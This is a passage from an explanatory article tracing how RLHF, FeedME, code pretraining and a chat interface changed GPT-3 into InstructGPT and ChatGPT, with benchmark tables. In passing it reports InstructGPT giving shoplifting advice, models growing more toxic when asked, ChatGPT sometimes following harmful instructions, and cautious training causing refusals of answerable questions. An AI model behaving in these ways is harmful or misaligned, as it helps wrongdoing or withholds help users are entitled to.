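| Toxicity, no instruction | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.228 | 0.234 |
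| Toxicity, told to be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.205 | 0.196 |
| Toxicity, told to be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.400 |
| Winogender (1 = no preference) | 0.735 | 0.503 | 0.618 | 0.737 |
| CrowS-Pairs (1 = no preference) | 0.410 | 0.241 | 0.326 | 0.413 |

**TruthfulQA** has 817 questions that invite a popular misconception, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. SFT nearly doubled the share of true answers but barely changed the share that were both true and informative, so most of its gain came from uninformative answers. PPO seems to have made the answers informative as well. However, the automated scoring overrated PPO's answers, as two of the test's creators pointed out to OpenAI. When people marked the answers, the gains were "small but significant", and the smallest InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size.

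Human feedback made the model follow instructions about **toxicity** more closely, whether they asked for less of it or more. The models continued 5,000 sentence openings, and an automatic tool called Perspective API scored the results for toxicity. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 only when the prompt told it to be polite and respectful. SFT achieved nearly all of that reduction, though labellers liked its continuations least, possibly because many were very short or broken. PPO had its clearest effect when the prompt asked for maximally biased and offensive language, which made the PPO models much more toxic than GPT-3.

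The **bias** tests present pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether a mechanic is "he" or "she", and measure how evenly the model divides its probability between them. InstructGPT's scores were almost identical to GPT-3's. SFT alone made the model favour one sentence more strongly, as did telling InstructGPT to be respectful. The measure is crude because a model that strongly favours the less stereotypical sentence scores as badly as one that favours the stereotype. Ouyang and colleagues saw no clear pattern in the sentences the models preferred.

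### The alignment tax

PPO without the pretraining term made GPT-3 worse at several standard tests. The next table also covers the largest models, but with worked examples in the prompt. SQuAD v2 and DROP consist of questions about a passage, and DROP's questions often require counting or arithmetic. Each test has its own scale, and higher scores are better.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | InstructGPT |
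|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Adding the pretraining term recovered all of the loss on SQuAD v2 and most of it on DROP and translation, and it raised the HellaSwag score above GPT-3's. The recovery was less complete when the prompt contained no worked examples. In that setting, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, SFT 15.8 and InstructGPT 15.2, so SFT alone was enough to cause most of the loss. Some scores also rose. On a small test of whether one sentence follows from another, a task on which GPT-3 had performed poorly, InstructGPT scored 76.5% and GPT-3 61.4%.

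Ouyang and colleagues tried a seemingly simpler fix on the 1.3-billion-parameter model, a stronger KL penalty for diverging from the original GPT-3. Even with a penalty 100 times the usual size, performance on SQuAD v2 and DROP didn't fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. Staying close to the original model on customers' prompts evidently does little to preserve abilities that those prompts seldom use.

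The pretraining term doubled the training time. It can also bring back bad behaviour learned from web text, which may be why InstructGPT scored lower on TruthfulQA than the model trained by PPO alone.

Training after the base stage now tends to improve scores on tests like these. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion weights. The base model solved 56% of GSM8K's maths problems on a single attempt, and a version trained to reason solved 93%. After the base stage, developers now train models on large amounts of maths and code, which InstructGPT's labellers did not supply.

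Further training has also continued to make models worse at predicting people's behaviour. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that base models predicted it better than their further-trained counterparts in almost every comparison. The difference was small on average, but it grew with successive generations of Qwen models because the base models improved and further training removed more of that improvement.

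### What carries over to ChatGPT

OpenAI published no comparable tests of ChatGPT, and although its launch post credited RLHF with large reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs, it gave no figures. InstructGPT's results are the best available guide because the two models share a training method. They suggest that ChatGPT's training made it much more likely to do what a user asked and somewhat more truthful. They don't establish the size of either change, because ChatGPT started from a newer model and was trained on different data.

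OpenAI wrote in its launch post that ChatGPT can answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes, challenge false premises and refuse inappropriate requests. InstructGPT's tests provide almost no evidence about the first two, because they scored single answers. In one of OpenAI's sample conversations, a user asks why some code isn't working. ChatGPT asks for more context, and the user replies that the error never surfaces and that the fault may lie in a channel, a device for passing data between parts of a program. ChatGPT follows up on this and answers that the program never closes the channel, but the user's code already has a line that closes it. The example shows the new conversational ability, but also a weakness OpenAI acknowledges in the post, that ChatGPT sometimes writes plausible but wrong answers.

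InstructGPT was known to be weak at challenging false premises. When someone asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few such questions and expected that collecting more would help. Such data might explain ChatGPT's reply to the question about Columbus coming to the US in 2015, although OpenAI hasn't said whether it collected any.

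ChatGPT differs most clearly from InstructGPT in refusing harmful requests. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 listed other questions, such as how to get away with murder, while InstructGPT gave advice on shoplifting. InstructGPT's labellers had put helpfulness first in the training data, so they had rewarded this behaviour. The same method can teach a model to refuse if labellers prefer refusals, and ChatGPT's behaviour suggests that OpenAI changed what it asked them to reward. OpenAI also used a filter, separate from the model, to warn about or block unsafe content. OpenAI acknowledged in its launch post that ChatGPT still sometimes followed harmful instructions, and that training a model to be more cautious makes it decline questions it could answer correctly.

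### Exam scores and confidence before and after

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023) compares OpenAI's next model before and after RLHF on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%, so the training that made GPT-4 a usable assistant barely improved its exam scores. This fits the view that a short run of RLHF mostly changes which of its abilities a model uses. An exam question already makes clear what kind of answer should follow, so the base model needs little help to use what it knows. RLHF did improve GPT-4's score on TruthfulQA, where the most familiar answer is often false.

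It also made GPT-4's confidence less trustworthy. A model is well calibrated if, among the answers to which it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% are right. The usual measure sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) · |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

On questions from the MMLU exam, GPT-4's calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.7 percentage points before training on human feedback to 7.4 after it.

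The formula for the best policy shows one way this can happen. Suppose a base model gives one answer a probability of 70% and another 30%, and the first answer is right 70% of the time on such questions. If the reward model scores the first answer 1 point higher and β = 1, its weight becomes 0.7 × e = 1.90 and its probability rises to 1.90 / (1.90 + 0.3) = 86%. The model is now overconfident, because the first answer is still right only 70% of the time.

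Text prediction doesn't push a model this way, because its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer occurs. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) makes this argument and tests it on three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The version trained on preferences with DPO was badly calibrated, while the base model and the version with only SFT did better.

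However, *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that SFT made several open models overconfident on MMLU, whichever instruction dataset their developers had used. Label smoothing, which trains the model to leave a little probability for tokens other than the one in the example, reduced the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. The theory about losses covers text similar to the training examples, so it may not apply to exam questions, which differ from the conversations used in SFT.

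Poor calibration has remained a problem since GPT-4. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six models with their base versions and found that instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7% on average but also raised calibration error by 13.1%. Putting the question in the chat format that people normally use added another 2.7% to the calibration error. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes the problem to developers' choice of tests. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses scores higher than one that says "I don't know" when it is uncertain.

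### Handling unfamiliar requests

InstructGPT's evaluations do not settle whether reinforcement learning helps with requests unlike those in training, which a public chatbot receives all the time. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, tested this on versions of LLaMA, Meta's 7-billion-weight base model. They compared SFT, RLHF with PPO, and best-of-16, in which the SFT model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one. They used GPT-4 to judge the answers after checking that its choices matched people's reasonably well.

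RLHF beat SFT on every test, familiar or not. Whether it also coped better with the change from familiar to unfamiliar depended on how large the change was:

- Models that had learned to summarise Reddit posts had to summarise news articles. All three methods lost about the same amount of quality.
- Models that had learned to follow instructions received instructions from other datasets. Again the losses were similar, although RLHF's lead over SFT in direct comparisons grew by about 3.5 percentage points.
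- The same models received requests with several steps that built on one another. Here RLHF lost much less quality than SFT.

The last result is a plausible reason why RLHF made such a difference to chatbots, but it comes from one set of requests and one small model. Best-of-16 beat RLHF at summarising, so a good reward model was useful for that task even without reinforcement learning, though RLHF did better at following instructions.

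Later work suggests that SFT's weakness lies partly in its data. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) found that SFT could match or beat reinforcement learning on two decision-making tasks when the examples used varied prompts and included written-out reasoning. When the prompt was fixed, the model had come to depend on its wording. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, in a simplified setting, that SFT handles new mixtures of problems if its examples cover the necessary methods often enough. Neither result is about learning from human preferences, so they qualify Kirk and colleagues' finding without overturning it.

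Preference training also works less well on new subjects. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026), by the same researchers as the Olmo 3 tests, compared five methods of preference training and found that some lost more quality than others when the subject changed. Further training on machine-labelled examples from the new subject recovered much of the lost quality but made the answers more alike.

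### Less varied answers

Kirk and colleagues had found the same trade-off. They had each model write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much the 16 differed. The RLHF model's summaries were more alike in wording and meaning than the SFT model's, although they contradicted one another about as often. Its summaries of different posts were also slightly more alike. Best-of-16 didn't make summaries of different posts more alike, so using a reward model can't be the whole cause. Their measures showed no meaningful difference on the longer answers to instructions, so the evidence covers only short summaries.

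Strengthening the KL penalty made the summaries worse and even less varied. The formula for the best policy predicts the opposite effect on variety, because a stronger penalty should keep the model closer to the more varied SFT model.

Kirk and colleagues started their comparison from SFT, so they couldn't see how much variety SFT had already removed. Karouzos and colleagues could, because Olmo 3's developers released the model at every stage. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured differences in meaning. The table shows how much of the base model's variety remained:

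| Version of Olmo 3 | After SFT | After preference training (DPO) | After reinforcement learning on checkable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, trained to reason before answering | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct, trained to answer directly | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero, with no SFT or DPO | – | – | 93% |

Preference training removed much of the variety from Instruct but very little from Think, which already had little. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the SFT data. Think learned from the solutions of just two other models, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. The comparison is imperfect because Instruct's SFT began from the Think model and regained some variety. Making Think answer without its reasoning steps didn't restore the variety.

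Other recent work also points to SFT as a cause of this narrowing. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) found that answers to open-ended questions were already very similar after SFT. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tested story writing with the earlier OLMo 2 models and found that the stage responsible for most of the narrowing depended on the training recipe and model size. RLHF can make a model's answers more uniform, as Kirk and colleagues showed, but it is often not the main cause in current models.

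Losing variety is sometimes an improvement, because wrong answers differ from one another in many ways. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 38% of the drop in variety remained on one set of programming problems and 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions, so on that test the model had settled on fewer ways of answering well.

The trade-off between quality and variety is sharpest in creative writing. A model acting as judge rated the stories of the fully trained Think and Instruct models above the base model's more than 97% of the time. But 16 attempts at a story from the trained models contained the equivalent of about 2.6 distinct stories, compared with 6.9 from the base model. A user who wants several different ideas may therefore have to ask for the differences explicitly.

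## What else changed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT

OpenAI released at least five language models between the original GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT two and a half years later. In that time it updated the training text, added large amounts of code, tried several tuning methods, and made the result available in a free chat window. Any of these changes could account for part of what users noticed in ChatGPT, so comparing GPT-3 with ChatGPT doesn't show what RLHF did.

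### From davinci to ChatGPT

OpenAI sold access to its models through an API, an interface that lets other companies' software send prompts and receive the output. There it called the largest GPT-3 model davinci and gave the successors similar names. How it had trained each one was mostly unclear until late 2022, when it published a web page called "Model index for researchers". OpenAI has since withdrawn the page, but Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, used it to draw a family tree. The main models were these:

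| Model | Released | Built from | Training that OpenAI described |
|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | 2020 | – | Predicting text |
| davinci-instruct-beta | 2021 | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning on labellers' answers |
| text-davinci-001 | By early 2022 | GPT-3 | FeedME (explained below) |
| code-davinci-002 | 2022 | GPT-3, in some unpublished way | Predicting text and code |
| text-davinci-002 | Early 2022 | code-davinci-002 | FeedME |
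| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Reinforcement learning with PPO |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | Supervised fine-tuning on conversations and instructions, then PPO |

Although its name suggests a coding tool, code-davinci-002 was the base model for the whole GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI didn't announce the series until it launched ChatGPT, so customers who moved from text-davinci-001 to text-davinci-002 in 2022 had no way of knowing that the base model had changed.

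The exact model ChatGPT was built from is uncertain. AIwire's *OpenAI’s New GPT-3.5 Chatbot Can Rhyme like Snoop Dogg* (2022) and Ye and colleagues describe it as based on text-davinci-003, but OpenAI wrote only that it started from a GPT-3.5 model that finished training in early 2022. In 2024, John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who led the work on ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel about "another instruction-following model trained with RL", released slightly earlier. That must be text-davinci-003, and he spoke of it as a separate project. Since the two models came out two days apart, they were probably both trained from the same earlier model.

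### FeedME and the confusion over text-davinci-002

FeedME, short for "Feedback Made Easy", is supervised fine-tuning on answers that labellers wrote and on model-written answers that labellers rated 7 out of 7 for overall quality.

Suppose a model asked about the moon landing writes a clear explanation 20% of the time and a technical one 80% of the time. Labellers give a 7 to 60% of the clear explanations and to 5% of the technical ones. Out of 100 answers, 12 clear and 4 technical ones then enter the training set, and a model that imitates the set perfectly will be clear 75% of the time. Leaving aside the answers that people wrote, the result of this filtering is

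p_new(y) = p_old(y) · P(rated 7 | y) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula for the best policy in RLHF has the same shape, with exp(r/β) in place of the chance of a top rating. FeedME therefore also reweights what a model can already do. But it wastes much of the labellers' work, because an answer rated 6 and an answer rated 1 are equally absent from the training set. It also has no reward model to extend their judgement to answers they haven't read.

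For most of 2022, many researchers thought text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model, and some blamed RLHF for its habit of repeatedly giving nearly the same answer. The mistake was easy to make because, when OpenAI introduced InstructGPT in January 2022, it called RLHF its core technique and said the InstructGPT models were now the default on its API. It mentioned only in a footnote that the API versions used a "similar but slightly different training method". The index named that method ten months later.

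This matters for chain-of-thought prompting because many of its best-known results come from text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had not trained with PPO. RLHF may still have influenced the model indirectly, through the top-rated answers. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, said that these answers came from a mix of earlier models, but he did not say how OpenAI had trained those models.

### Test scores at each stage

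Ye and colleagues tested six of the models on 21 datasets covering nine kinds of language task. They used gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat model that OpenAI offered on its API in early 2023, to represent ChatGPT. The table shows results on three of the datasets, with either no examples or three examples in the prompt. In SQuAD 1.1, the model answers questions about a passage, and the score measures how much the words in its answer overlap with those in the correct answer. In the laptop reviews, the model judges what the reviewer thought of a particular feature. In CoNLL 2003, it picks out names in news stories.

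| Model | SQuAD 1.1, no examples | SQuAD 1.1, three | Laptop reviews, no examples | Laptop reviews, three | CoNLL 2003, no examples | CoNLL 2003, three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 73.4 | 85.4 | 85.2 | 83.3 | 18.9 | 35.7 |
| code-davinci-002 | 83.6 | 86.6 | 92.9 | 97.0 | 69.0 | 54.5 |
| text-davinci-002 | 78.6 | 82.7 | 86.4 | 85.4 | 54.7 | 61.6 |
| text-davinci-003 | 66.8 | 89.6 | 83.8 | 85.9 | 50.5 | 57.7 |
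| gpt-3.5-turbo | 55.3 | 80.7 | 85.6 | 90.8 | 43.4 | 57.7 |

The scores don't rise steadily from one model to the next. Although OpenAI had not tuned code-davinci-002 to follow instructions, it beat text-davinci-001 in every column. The later tuned models mostly scored lower than code-davinci-002, and Ye and colleagues call this drop an alignment tax. But they tested code-davinci-002 on only 100 items per dataset, so a difference of a few points may be due to chance.

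Part of the decline also comes from how answers are scored. GPT-3.5-turbo tends to answer in full sentences, which lowers its overlap with a reference answer of two or three words. On SQuAD 1.1, its answers matched the reference exactly 27.9% of the time without examples and 63.6% of the time when the prompt included three examples with short answers.

The original davinci, by contrast, could do several of the tasks without examples, but only if the prompt ended with the word "Answer". When Ye and colleagues deleted that word, the model mostly stopped producing anything they could score. Much of the ability was therefore present in 2020, but it depended on a cue few ordinary users would think to type.

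Later training did not make the models much better at ignoring misleading text. When Ye and colleagues added a misleading sentence to the SQuAD passages, scores with three examples fell from 85.4 to 65.9 for text-davinci-001, from 89.6 to 68.0 for text-davinci-003, and from 80.7 to 58.0 for gpt-3.5-turbo.

Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 seems like a natural way to measure the effect of RLHF, since OpenAI trained the first with FeedME and the second with PPO. Ye and colleagues found the two about equal on most tasks, though text-davinci-003 was worse at classifying sentiment and at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. They concluded that RLHF makes a model's responses more human-like without directly improving its performance. In its list of models, OpenAI later described the two as having "similar capabilities".

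Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* is more enthusiastic about text-davinci-003, though Scale supplied the human feedback for that model and so had an interest in the result. Its staff had text-davinci-003 and text-davinci-002 sort 250 Yelp reviews into positive, negative and neutral. With four examples in the prompt, text-davinci-003 did slightly worse, at 87.2% against 91.6%. Without examples, it was more than 30% more accurate than text-davinci-002, and about as good as text-davinci-002 with examples. It could also write a rhyming poem on request, which the older model largely failed to do. Its one-sentence summaries were longer, averaging 42 words against 23 for text-davinci-002.

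These findings are easier to reconcile if tuning mainly reduces the work of writing a good prompt. Ye and colleagues chose the three best-performing prompts for each dataset, which would hide that advantage. Their tasks also had short answers that a program could mark, while OpenAI's customers mostly wanted the models to write something.

Even with better tests, the comparison would not isolate the effect of RLHF. Text-davinci-002 had already learned from human ratings through FeedME, so both models show much of the effect of human feedback. Text-davinci-003 also came out months later, and OpenAI warned in its index that it generally trained each model on the best data available at the time, so the newer model may have had better example answers or an updated base model. The InstructGPT paper's comparison with a supervised model is much better controlled.

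### Newer text and computer code

The new base model, which may have brought the biggest jump, was trained on data that ran to the middle of 2021, at least a year later than GPT-3's. The data included billions of lines of source code from public collections such as GitHub. Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 also accepted about 4,100 tokens at a time, twice as many as GPT-3, which leaves more room for a conversation. OpenAI hasn't published how much code it used or how long it trained the model.

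Most of the debate has been about the code. In a blog post published less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release, Fu, Peng and Khot (2022) tried to trace its abilities to their sources. They suggested that code was at least partly responsible for the improvement between the 001 and 002 models, especially in step-by-step reasoning. Yang's slides, *Tracing Emergent Abilities of Language Models*, are based mostly on that post and list the reasons for expecting this. A program runs as a sequence of steps, much like a chain of thought, and programmers habitually break complex tasks into smaller ones. Code also contains many long-distance connections, such as a closing bracket that matches an opening bracket far above it, so predicting code may teach a model to keep track of distant text.

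OpenAI used FeedME for both text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, so a change of tuning method can't explain the difference between them. With worked steps in the prompt, accuracy on MultiArith rose from 36.8% for the first model to 93.0% for the second. The improvement probably comes from the base model, but the base model changed in several ways at once, and the FeedME data may have improved as well. Heavy training on code can't be necessary for a chain of thought to help, because the original GPT-3 had no such training and writing out the steps still greatly raised its score on the same problems.

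Isolating the effect of code requires training otherwise identical models on different mixtures of code and text. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, did this in two ways. In the first, every model trained on 132 billion tokens, with the share of code ranging from none to 90%, to test whether code helps more than the text it replaces. In the second, every model trained on the same 132 billion tokens of text, plus up to 132 billion tokens of code. They also trained models on text alone, matched for total length, to separate the effect of code from the effect of more data. They trained five models on each mixture, each from a different random starting point.

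More code made the models better at arithmetic and at tasks whose output has a formal structure, such as turning "A hedgehog ate the cake" into logical notation. It could also make them worse at tasks that depend on grammar or knowledge of the world. This supports a narrow version of what Fu and colleagues proposed. Code seems to help with the kinds of problem on which chains of thought help most.

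The models had only about 374 million weights, though, less than a four-hundredth as many as GPT-3, and models of that size usually do worse when they write out steps. Schulman told Patel that if this kind of transfer failed in a small model, it might still work in a large one, because large models may learn computations that several subjects can share while small ones rely more on memorising. He added that he knew of no public experiments on code and reasoning, and that they're hard to do because nobody can afford to pretrain many large models.

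Petty and colleagues discuss some evidence from a larger model. Ma and colleagues trained a model with 2.6 billion weights on text and code, and found it better at chains of thought and at legal and scientific reasoning than a text-only model of the same size. But it was trained on about 42 billion tokens and the text-only model on about 26.5 billion, so the extra data may explain part of the gain. Code probably helped GPT-3.5 with maths, but we don't know how much of the jump to 93.0% it explains.

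### Whether tuning adds abilities or only style

Yang's slides also argue that instruction tuning is unlikely to give a model new abilities and more likely to unlock those it has, because it uses very little data compared with pretraining. OpenAI had said the same of InstructGPT, whose tuning took less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining.

The small percentage makes the claim plausible but doesn't prove it, since a short course of training can teach a behaviour that hardly existed before. For example, ChatGPT habitually started sentences with "As a language model trained by OpenAI", which GPT-3 would have been very unlikely to write. Leike told Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that nobody had explicitly put the line into the training. It emerged during the process, and human raters ranked it highly.

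The 2023 paper *LIMA* proposes the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the boldest form of the unlocking view. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it only which formats to use when talking to people. If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. In a university lecture, *Chain of thought prompting, Instruction tuning*, Schmidt (2023) presented something close to this as the consensus of the time, but he also warned his students that the research was full of contradictory findings.

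One of his examples was Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA with 7 billion weights. Its five student authors compared its answers blind with those of text-davinci-003, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. A little tuning had apparently brought a small model level with one of OpenAI's best. The result is weaker support for the hypothesis than it seems, because the instructions included requests like rewriting a sentence in the third person and making up an email signature for a graduate student. Two models can tie on these and still differ greatly in what they know and how well they reason. Schmidt himself called the chatbot evaluations of the time poor.

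OpenAI's tests provide better evidence for the hypothesis. RLHF barely changed GPT-4's average score on multiple-choice exams, and a carefully written few-shot prompt, without any tuning, closed much of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT.

The hypothesis that tuning mostly changes style fits later models much less well. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning made R1-Zero about five times as accurate on a maths competition, and a small model fine-tuned on R1's written reasoning could solve problems it had never solved before. These gains are more than changes of format. Even lighter tuning can affect reasoning. Google found that instruction tuning without worked solutions made PaLM worse at it. The hypothesis describes InstructGPT reasonably well, and probably the first ChatGPT, but it doesn't hold for all training after the base stage.

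Preference scores alone can't show whether a model's answers became more accurate or just more appealing, because people respond to style as well as substance. In the 2024 interview, Patel pointed out that the latest GPT-4 had an Elo score about 100 points above the original's, and Schulman attributed most of the gain to training after the base stage. On the usual Elo scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of head-to-head comparisons, which is a large improvement for users.

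### Training on conversations

Liam Fedus, a scientist at OpenAI who worked on ChatGPT, told Heaven that the conversations in its training data had "a big positive impact". He said the rest of the method was similar to InstructGPT's, which is why OpenAI hadn't wanted to present the model as a fundamental advance.

Schulman explained to Patel why conversations might be better training material than single instructions. The earlier models' task was in effect to continue a text helpfully, which he thought was poorly defined for both the model and the people labelling its answers. Most people already have an idea of how a helpful robot should behave in conversation, so labellers found it easier to work out what was wanted, and the model ended up with a more coherent personality. He also found that the chat models were better at recognising their own limitations. This excited him because it showed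 that fairly simple methods could do a lot to reduce problems such as invented facts, even if they couldn't eliminate them.

The chat project grew out of WebGPT, an earlier OpenAI system that answered questions using a web browser. People often ask follow-up questions, so a conversational version was the obvious next step. Schulman's team worked on it for most of 2022. After GPT-4 finished training that August, many at OpenAI lost interest in chat for a while because the new model was much stronger. The team eventually combined the conversation data with the instruction-following data, hoping to get the strengths of both.

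Comparing ChatGPT with text-davinci-003 gives a rough idea of what the conversations added, since both came from the GPT-3.5 series and went through reinforcement learning. Schulman thought that putting text-davinci-003 behind a chat window would have come "decently close" to ChatGPT. He recalled that text-davinci-003 was good at writing and poetry but weaker on facts and on knowing what it didn't know. Ye and colleagues found text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT's gpt-3.5-turbo similar on most of their tasks, with gpt-3.5-turbo behind on a few, perhaps because it was a smaller model. Their tests didn't cover conversation, so Schulman's judgement is the better guide here, even though he gave no figures.

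OpenAI didn't get everything it wanted from the conversations. Leike said that the model was supposed to ask a follow-up question when a request was unclear, but OpenAI admitted in the launch post that the model usually guessed what the user meant.

### A free chat window

Leike told Heaven that customers had been able to use essentially the same models through the API for nearly a year before the launch, and that he didn't consider ChatGPT fundamentally more capable than those models. Schulman agreed that standard benchmarks showed no substantial difference, but he thought ChatGPT was more accessible and better at inferring what people wanted. Schmidt went further in his lecture, telling students that text-davinci-002 had "basically same functionality as ChatGPT" and that the "user interface is key".

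A chat window is technically simple. The model keeps no memory of earlier messages, so the program adds each new message to the conversation so far and sends the whole text as the next prompt. Any developer could have built one around text-davinci-002. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that he expected somebody to do it, and that OpenAI went ahead only after nobody had. OpenAI's rules may partly explain why nobody did, because they prohibited many kinds of chatbot for a long time.

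The chat window also changes what a person can get out of the same weights. Someone using GPT-3 through the API had to set up the task in a single prompt, ideally with examples. In a chat, a user who finds an explanation of the moon landing too difficult can ask for an easier one, and the first attempt serves as context for the second. Schulman said that users "can get to what they want by going back and forth".

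Training, rather than the interface, led ChatGPT to refuse to help with crimes on which InstructGPT had given advice, and gave it a better grasp of its own limits. The interface does much more to explain ChatGPT's popularity, which is often what people mean when they ask what made it different. ChatGPT was free, required no programming, and had more than a million users within a week, according to AIwire.

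A good model in a chat window may not be enough to explain ChatGPT's popularity. Before the launch, OpenAI let 30 or 40 friends and relatives try the chatbot. They "basically liked it, but no one really raved about it", Schulman told Kara Manke of UC Berkeley. He attributed the later enthusiasm mainly to ease of use, and partly to ChatGPT making things up a little less often than earlier models. He also thought people were learning from one another by showing their friends what they had got it to do. That could hardly have happened in a private test with a few dozen people, or through an API that OpenAI had never marketed to the public.

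## ChatGPT and BERT-style models on the same tasks

Researchers soon compared ChatGPT with BERT as well as with earlier GPT models. The usual view was that GPT-style models write well but do worse than even the smaller BERT on language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. *Can ChatGPT Understand Too?* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this was true of ChatGPT.

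### Eight tasks from GLUE

Zhong and colleagues compared ChatGPT with four BERT-style models on eight tasks from GLUE, the benchmark on which Devlin and colleagues had reported BERT's main results. The four models were the base and large sizes of BERT and of RoBERTa, a 2019 successor with almost the same design but more training. The researchers fine-tuned each model separately on each task's full training set. They gave ChatGPT no examples, only a question such as "do these two sentences have the same semantics?", in wording that ChatGPT had generated.

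Access to ChatGPT was limited, so the researchers sampled only 25 items for each possible answer, and 50 pairs for STS-B, the similarity task. The scores for CoLA and STS-B are correlations with human labels, multiplied by 100. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | What the model has to judge | BERT-base | RoBERTa-large | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 56.4 | 65.3 | 56.0 |
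| SST-2 | Whether a comment on a film is positive | 88.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences mean the same | 90.0 | 92.0 | 66.0 |
| QQP | Whether two questions mean the same | 80.0 | 90.0 | 78.0 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are, from 0 to 5 | 83.0 | 92.9 | 80.9 |
| MNLI, matched | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or neither | 82.7 | 88.0 | 89.3 |
| MNLI, mismatched | The same, on kinds of text absent from the training set | 82.7 | 90.7 | 81.3 |
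| QNLI | Whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 84.0 | 94.0 | 84.0 |
| RTE | Whether one sentence follows from another | 70.0 | 84.0 | 88.0 |
| GLUE average | | 79.2 | 87.8 | 78.7 |

ChatGPT's average was half a point below BERT-base's and 9.1 points below RoBERTa-large's. BERT-large (85.4) and RoBERTa-base (84.7) also beat it comfortably.

Zhong and colleagues write that ChatGPT beat all four BERT-style models on inference "by a large margin". That is fair for BERT-base on RTE, where ChatGPT got 44 of 50 pairs right and BERT-base got 35. But ChatGPT beat RoBERTa-large by only two pairs on RTE and one pair out of 75 on matched MNLI, and it did worse than all four models on mismatched MNLI. With only 50 pairs, ChatGPT's RTE score of 88% has a margin of error of about nine points. When the researchers ran ChatGPT on the whole RTE set, its score fell to 83.8%, but they did not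 report the fine-tuned models' scores on that set.

ChatGPT's weakness on MRPC is much clearer. It recognised true paraphrases as often as BERT-base did, 88% of the time, but it rejected only 44% of the pairs that differed in meaning, against 92% for BERT-base. In two of its mistakes, both sentences reported a rise or a fall in some value but gave different amounts. Many people would say such sentences mean roughly the same thing. The fine-tuned models had learned from thousands of examples which differences MRPC's labellers counted as changes in meaning, while ChatGPT had only the word "semantics" to guide it.

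### How much better prompts helped

Zhong and colleagues then gave ChatGPT worked examples, an instruction to answer step by step, or examples that included the reasoning:

| Prompt | GLUE average | MRPC | STS-B | RTE, 50 pairs | RTE, whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 78.7 | 66.0 | 80.9 | 88.0 | 83.8 |
| One example | 78.5 | 66.0 | 87.4 | 80.0 | 83.4 |
| Five examples | 83.8 | 76.0 | 89.0 | 86.0 | 84.4 |
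| "Step by step", no examples | 83.7 | 78.0 | 87.1 | 90.0 | 85.9 |
| One example with reasoning | 84.3 | 82.0 | 89.1 | 92.0 | 87.0 |
| Five examples with reasoning | 86.2 | 82.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 | 89.9 |
| RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned | 87.8 | 92.0 | 92.9 | 84.0 | – |

The best prompt cut RoBERTa-large's lead over ChatGPT from 9.1 points to 1.6. With it, ChatGPT beat RoBERTa-large on grammar and RTE and matched it on sentiment, but was still 10 points behind on MRPC. A single example without reasoning slightly lowered ChatGPT's average score, although the paper reports that every strategy helped. In a test of five different single examples on the grammar task, ChatGPT did better with examples that resembled the test sentences.

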